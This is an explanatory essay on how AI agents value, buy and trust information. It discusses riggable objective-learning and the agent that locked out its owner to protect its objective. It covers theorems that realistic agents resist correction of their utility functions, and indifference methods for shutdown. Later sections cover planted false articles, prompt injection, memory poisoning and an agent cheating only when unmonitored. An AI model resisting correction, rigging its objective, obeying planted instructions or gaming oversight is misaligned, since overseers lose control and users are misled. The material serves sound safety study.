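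Both agents cared about their parents' answers because the answers set the objective, not because they were informative. The first agent therefore bought an answer that made its objective easy to satisfy, and the second avoided one that would have made it hard. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable. They prefer one that the agent can't influence at all, in which the right objective depends only on facts outside the agent's control.

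An agent told to maximize whatever people will write in an envelope in an hour has a reason to write the message itself. It loses that reason if it is told instead to maximize what they *would have written* if they had never switched it on. It can still forge a message, but it can't learn from the forgery what they would have written.

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) applies this idea to a robot that is supposed to give wristbands to adults at a concert and later earns rewards for selling drinks to anyone who has one, so it gives everybody a wristband. If its reward for a sale instead depends on whether the customer would have had a wristband had the robot always checked ID, it gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults.

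This solution makes later correction harder. Armstrong and colleagues note that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. So the designers have to specify in advance whose answer counts and what counts as asking.

### Protecting an objective, or not minding if it changes

The agent that locked out its owner was protecting its objective. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) work out which agents would protect their objectives if they could rewrite themselves. In one example, a chess-playing AI discovers a command that would replace its utility function with one that is always at its maximum.

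- A hedonistic agent judges each future by the utility function it will have then. It uses the command, since every future will then seem perfect.
- An ignorant agent doesn't foresee that rewriting itself will change its behavior. It is indifferent to using the command and may do so by accident.
- A realistic agent foresees how it would behave and judges the result by its *present* function. It doesn't use the command, because its future self would have no reason to win at chess.

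*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) argues that an agent which judges changes by its present utility function won't change that function. Everitt and colleagues prove a stronger result for realistic agents. If such an agent starts with an optimal policy, any policy it adopts later will also be optimal by its original standard, even if it breaks ties arbitrarily.

The theorem applies to bad objectives as well as good ones. Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent will resist designers who try to correct a mistaken utility function. If its designers meant its utility function to change as it learned, the agent may even modify itself to stop learning.

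Indifference methods try to remove this resistance by compensating the agent for the change. When its utility function changes from u to v, Armstrong's method gives it the new utility

v − (expected v if the change happens) + (expected u if it doesn't).

Suppose the forest agent expects to grow 87 trees if nobody reprograms it and to create 500 square meters of meadow if its owner does. After the change, its utility is the area of meadow in square meters, minus 500, plus 87. It therefore expects a utility of 87 either way and wouldn't give up ten trees to stop her from reprogramming it. It also wouldn't give up eight trees to learn her wishes, because it plans as if the change will never happen.

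The agent also has no reason to help with the change. Armstrong notes that it may take the button apart if it needs the materials, and that it would sacrifice anything it will value later for a tiny gain now. For example, the forest agent would destroy all the meadow seed to save one tree. Carey finds a similar weakness in a simple version that compensates the agent only once it reaches the point where people can press the button. That agent lets people switch it off if avoiding that point would leave it slightly worse off, but avoids the point if doing so would leave it slightly better off.

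### When an agent can gain by reconsidering its values

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* argues that an agent can also gain by making its own values more precise. In its example, an arborist and a baker both want the same rare orange. Splitting it seems to leave each with half of what they want, until they realize that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind.

In their model, an agent first rates a broad option, then distinguishes two versions of it and picks the better one. Suppose the forest agent has instructions to "look after the forest" and rates planting the clearing at 5. It thinks that after reflection it will rate one way of planting at 8 and the other at 2, but it doesn't yet know which is which. If it would otherwise be equally likely to choose either, reflection raises its expected utility from 5 to 8.

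The paper proves that refining the current best option always has positive expected value if reflection uses no resources and two conditions hold. The agent must think that versions of the option might differ in value, and its current rating of the option must equal the rating it expects to give after reflection. If each round of reflection uses resources and the gains keep shrinking, the agent should continue until the next expected gain is smaller than the value of the resources needed for that round. With expected gains of 3, 1 and 0.3 and resources worth 0.5 used per round, it should stop after two rounds.

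The theorem covers agents that clarify commitments they already have, so it doesn't guarantee that an AI will adopt people's commitments. The agent told to "look after the forest" might ask the owner what she meant and learn that she wanted to keep the clearing as a meadow. An agent certain that only trees count could refine its plan for the clearing only by deciding which trees to plant there.

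## How current AI agents buy and trust information

We know what the forest agent should pay for news because we assumed its objective. A language-model agent is a language model that works in steps and can search the web, run tests or ask someone a question along the way. It is harder to assess because nobody has written down its utility function. Experimenters therefore give it a scored task, work out how an agent whose only objective was a high score would gather information, and compare that with what the language-model agent does.

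*Paying to Know* (2026) describes shopping agents that would pay small sums for verified facts about products. It identifies the central open problem as how such an agent should decide which facts to buy and when to stop.

### Scoring an agent against an ideal one

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, define the rational-agent benchmark as the expected score of an ideal agent that sees a signal. This agent knows how likely each signal is in each state, conditionalizes on what it sees and picks the best act. The baseline is the same agent's expected score without the signal, and the value of information is the benchmark minus the baseline. For the perfect report on blight, the benchmark is 94 trees and the baseline is 87.

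If we give a language model this report for free and it ends up with 91 trees on average, it has gained four of the seven extra trees that the report made possible. If it ends up with 85, it would have done better to spray without reading anything. No agent with the same signals can beat the benchmark on average, so any shortfall comes from how the agent used those signals.

When signals have a price, the ideal agent also chooses which ones to buy, and the benchmark is its expected score after paying. A real agent can fall short of that benchmark by buying too much, buying too little or misusing what it bought. The total score doesn't distinguish these mistakes, so the most useful experiments also record what the agent bought.

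Guo and colleagues developed the benchmark to evaluate explanations of AI predictions. An explanation computed from facts the ideal agent already has is worth nothing to that agent, but it can help a person who hasn't worked out what those facts imply. An experiment with boxes shows that such explanations can help language models in the same way.

### Too much searching and too little

Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, gave the small open model Qwen3-8B puzzles with three boxes, one of which held a prize worth 1. The model could guess at any time or check a box first, but each check multiplied its final reward by a factor γ. They compared it with a rule that guesses once some box is more than γ likely to hold the prize, and otherwise checks the likeliest box. (The rule is exact for two boxes but not always for three. If one box has a 50% chance, the others have 25%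 each and γ is 0.55, guessing at once is worth 0.5 and following the rule is worth 0.43.)

Without the boxes' probabilities, which the rule depends on, the model matched the rule in 23% of 100 puzzles. With the probabilities in its prompt, it matched the rule in 94%. When the experimenters kept the probabilities in the prompt but switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning, it matched the rule in only 20%.

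In real tasks, the model must estimate the numbers itself. Ding and colleagues asked the same model 1,000 factual questions and let it search once for each answer, but searching multiplied its reward by a factor between 0.1 and 0.65. It answered 23% correctly from memory and 58% if it always searched, so for an average question, searching raises the expected reward only if the factor is above about 0.39. The model searched 98% of the time without step-by-step reasoning and 61% of the time with it, but even with reasoning, it adjusted how often it searched only weakly to the factor. When the experimenters told it how likely it was to know each answer, it adjusted much better, though its average reward rose only from 0.283 to 0.293.

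Language models often search more than they need to. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that models made an average of 0.62 searches per question when 0.36 would have been enough. *SAAS* (2026) attributes this to training that rewards only correct final answers. Such training encourages searching because it often helps with hard questions, but the reward doesn't distinguish necessary searches from unnecessary ones.

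Agents can also judge search results useless and keep spending actions on more searches. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, 2026) gave seven agents questions that required two facts, a budget of eight actions and a search tool that sometimes broke and returned irrelevant text. The models whose judgments they recorded called a broken tool's results useless 97–100% of the time. But after five such results in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions, and otherwise usually searched until the budget ran out. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and answered one. When the experimenters made it answer all 284, it got 114 right.

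Telling the models that each search would take 0.05 off their score, and a correct answer would add 1, didn't fix this. The smallest models still waited until their last action to answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 now answered almost every question, but whether or not its searches had been useful. A rule in the surrounding software that forced an answer after five useless results in a row worked for every model. Zhang and colleagues chose five using practice questions, so the rule is good but not necessarily optimal.

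Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, found errors in both directions on a single task. Their agents had 60 noisy measurements to find the best of 160,000 simulated proteins, and could use each one to test a new candidate or re-test an old one. Re-testing helps only if it might change the final pick, and it uses up a measurement that could have found a better candidate. No one has calculated the optimal policy for this task, so Karim and Keon compared the models with simple scripted strategies. One such strategy re-tests its best candidate a fixed number of times per round and uses the remaining measurements to test variations on it.

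| | Measurements spent on re-testing | True value of final pick (best possible 8.76) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 |
| Scripted strategy | 24% | 7.87 |

Karim and Keon tuned the scripted strategy after the runs, an advantage the models didn't have. On data from one real protein, GPT-6.1 Sol picked a better candidate than this strategy did, though the difference may be due to chance.

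The three models that re-tested most seem to have done so because they could not come up with new candidates. A summary of their own readings hardly changed their behavior, but a list of untried candidates made all three re-test less. Gemini 3.1 Pro re-tested too little and often picked a winner based on one lucky reading.

Agents have explored too little in other experiments. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents delegated 50 tasks in a row, choosing one of two partners each time. They usually settled on one partner within a few rounds, and in many runs it was the worse one. A standard exploration rule tried both and then mostly used the better one.

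The same model can buy too much information in one task and too little in another. In an example from *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026), a model found the best of 14 options early, worth 93.29, but paid 134 to inspect them all and ended with −40.71. After training on such tasks, it stopped after eight inspections, which cost 27, and ended with 66.29. In another example, the untrained model spent most of its budget before it had looked at all the items, while the trained model looked at every item first.

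People don't buy the right amount of information either. In *Choosing and Using Information in Evaluation Decisions* (2025), participants could buy signals about a candidate for 5 cents each. In about half of cases, they stopped when another signal would have been worth more than 50 cents to them.

The best recent models can choose information better than experts do. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research, with 40 hours of computing time on one chip for each attempt. Participants only designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best expert attempt on each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This comparison with people doesn't measure how close the model came to an ideal agent.

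*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) charged AI systems and physicians estimated real-world prices for medical tests. MAI-DxO, a system that coordinates language models, was four times as accurate as experienced physicians and spent less.

### Asking people the right question

In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025) adapted Battleship so that a player could either shoot at a square or ask a yes-or-no question of a partner who could see the whole board. Their Bayesian strategy simulates boards that fit what is known so far and looks for the question that would reduce uncertainty most, usually one with a roughly even chance of "yes". It asks the question only if the answer would raise the chance of a hit on the next shot by enough to justify the delay.

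Llama-4-Scout asked questions that could not have given it new information 18.5% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 14.6% of the time. GPT-5 played at least as well as the average of 42 human players. When Grand and colleagues added their Bayesian strategies to Llama-4-Scout, its win rate against people rose from 8% to 82%.

But a question can reduce uncertainty without improving a decision. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could tell which questions would improve their decisions. The agents had 43 planning tasks, such as planning delivery routes and nurses' shifts. An agent's records lack some of the facts it needs, so it must get them from a simulated manager who answers only specific questions and can send at most 15 messages. Tang and colleagues modeled the manager on 79 sessions with real people.

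For each missing fact, a solver calculates the worst loss the safest plan could suffer if the agent doesn't know whether the fact holds. This measure needs no probabilities, so it differs in size from the value of information we have used. The same facts are worthless under both measures, because both are zero when one plan is best whether or not the fact holds.

In one task, a candy maker doesn't know that the prices of two ingredients have changed. At the true price of glucose syrup, the best possible profit falls from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best recipe stays the same, so there is no reason to ask about it. The true price of maltose does change the best recipe. The syrup price changes only the forecast, like news about the forest when the sprayer is broken.

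Tang and colleagues paired facts that mattered with similar ones that didn't. For example, it might matter that one van must be back by 10:00 but not that another must be back by 10:40. Three of the four models they tested, GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, asked questions regularly, while GLM-5.3 Flash asked hardly any. Before submitting a first plan, the three uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of the similar facts that didn't. This difference disappeared in the largest group of tasks, although GPT-6.1 Sol asked more questions there than in the textbook-sized ones.

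Missing facts were the main difficulty. GPT-6.1 Sol's first plan was unworkable in 58% of tasks. On a scale where 0 is the best plan and 1 is an unworkable one, its average loss was 0.60 when it had to ask for facts and 0.03 when it had every fact from the start.

### Planted and repeated documents

An agent that buys the right amount of information can still trust the wrong source. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built four small artificial internets with 15,476 articles about invented people and events, so that models couldn't answer from memory. They asked six models 587 questions, ten times each, with and without one false article at the top of the first search results. Several other articles supported the correct answer, and the agents could read any number of articles.

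The false article cut GPT-5's accuracy from 65.1% to 18.2%, and o3, o1 and GPT-4o had similar drops. The models rarely searched much further when sources conflicted, and their confidence in wrong answers stayed high. Trusting the first result may be a reasonable habit when no one has manipulated the search ranking, but it means that anyone who can influence the ranking can easily mislead the agent.

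These models are now more than a year old, but the weakness persists. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (November 2026) found that nearly all the models it tested were more likely to adopt a wrong answer if a document supporting it came first in their search. When the models were given all the documents in full and didn't have to search, the order made little detectable difference. This suggests that the problem is more in how the models search for documents than in how they weigh them.

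Repetition can also mislead a model. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave pairs of tables that disagreed about a fictional fact to 13 open-weight models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. The models generally trusted government agencies most, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. But when a social media user's table appeared twice, every model favored it over the government's.

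In the forest example, a report of blight from a source with 80% accuracy raises the probability of blight from 30% to 63%. Reading the same report again should leave it at 63%, but an agent that mistook the copy for a second, independent report would raise it to 87%.

When Schuster and colleagues instead listed two social media users above a single copy of the table, the models still favored the government. The models were therefore responding to repeated text rather than to the number of people behind a claim. Telling them to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. Extra training of one small model removed up to 79% of the effect of repetition. All these models had to choose an answer without reasoning first, so the results may not apply to models that reason.

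### Audits of chatbots

Audits test publicly used products with false claims that are in circulation. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. The rates varied widely between chatbots, and The Decoder reports 10% for Claude and 17% for Gemini.

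Part of the explanation is that chatbots had stopped refusing to answer. Between the two audits, developers let chatbots respond to more prompts and gave them access to the web, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). A chatbot can avoid repeating false claims by refusing to answer, but then the user gets no information from it.

In January 2026, NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots, including ChatGPT-5.2, on ten false claims, and the chatbots repeated them more than 28% of the time (*Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor*, 2026). For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions in mid-July about 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. Half of the questions assumed the story was true. One, for example, asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had shelled. The chatbots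 debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. The first page of search engine results left the stories unchallenged more often than the chatbots did.

We can't read these figures as a trend, because the claims, the questions and the scoring changed. They also measure only one kind of error, accepting false claims, so a chatbot that rejected every claim would get a perfect score. To find out whether chatbots discount sources correctly, an audit would also have to include surprising claims that are true.

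### Text that gives orders

A false article changes an agent's beliefs, and the agent then chooses the act that best serves its objective given those beliefs. But retrieved text can also contain an instruction addressed to the agent. A language model receives both its user's requests and the pages it retrieves as text, so it may follow instructions in the page. Researchers call such a planted instruction a prompt injection, and Shah and Ozgur distinguish it from the false articles in their experiment.

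Good's theorem doesn't cover such text, because its proof assumes that after any report the agent picks the act with the highest expected utility. This assumption also limits the harm a false report can do, since the report can lead the agent only to acts that would be best under some belief. A false report might lead the forest agent to leave a blighted forest unsprayed and keep 40 trees, but an instruction could make it cut the forest down, which no belief about blight would make it do.

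Suppose the news service's reports are perfect, but with probability h someone has replaced the report with an instruction to cut down every tree, which the agent obeys. Reading the report is worth 94(1 − h) − 87 trees, so the agent should refuse even a free report if h is above 7/94, about 7.4%. If the service were instead just wrong 7.4% of the time, it would still be worth 5.6 trees. The agent has the same reason to refuse as Ann, who feared that she would overreact to a coin toss, but here someone else chooses the mistake.

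One protection is to have a separate program read the page and pass on only one word, "healthy" or "blighted". An instruction on the page might still make the program choose the wrong word, but that could do no more harm than a false report.

An agent can't ignore all instructions, because its user may send new ones. *CAPTURE* (2026) considers an agent that remembers a user's preferences and has to tell a real change of mind from an entry that someone else planted in its memory. It can decide alone or ask the user. Suppose a wrong decision loses 1, asking loses 0.05, and the agent gets the wrong answer from the user 10% of the time. Always asking then loses 0.15 on average, so it is better than never asking if the agent would otherwise be wrong more than 15% of the time. The 10% error rate is assumed, so the calculation doesn't show how reliable users' answers are.

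### What the tests show about objectives

An agent that obeys a planted instruction may have no stable objective, or it may have a stable aim of doing what its user wants and wrongly believe that the user wrote the instruction. We could test for this false belief by telling the agent who wrote the instruction. If it still obeyed, the false belief couldn't be the reason.

Poor buying is just as hard to interpret. An agent that keeps querying a broken tool might want to appear thorough, overestimate its chances, or be following a habit from training. Changing one thing at a time helps to separate these explanations. In Karim and Keon's experiment, a list of candidates reduced re-testing, so those models probably weren't re-testing for its own sake. When Zhang and colleagues doubled the budget, small models that knew the limit answered at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth but got no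 more answers right. This is good evidence that they weren't weighing the value of each search, but it doesn't show what else, if anything, they were pursuing.

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) try to distinguish a model's lack of ability from its failure to use the abilities it has. They measure how well a model performs each part of a task, then predict its score on the whole task if it used those abilities fully. If random choices would score 10, full use of its abilities would score 20, and the model scores 16, its goal-directedness is 0.6.

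In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested several models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. In one task, the models had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks after taking noisy measurements of each block's height. They took fewer measurements than when estimating a block's height was their only job, and encouraging prompts helped only somewhat. The tasks measure how fully a model pursues a goal that someone has just given it, so a model could score 1 on every task and still have no goal that lasts from one prompt to the next.

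Buying information well also doesn't show whether an agent wants to solve a research problem or only to get a high score on it. Both kinds of agent would usually run the same experiments, just as the agent that wanted trees and the one that wanted a high number on its screen paid the same for news when neither could rig the screen. They differ when cheating is possible. Jaffe and Sherburn checked for cheating and found none in the final submissions of Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. However, a monitor reviewed every proposed experiment before it ran, and an agent that expected to be caught would have had no reason to cheat, even if it wanted only a high score.
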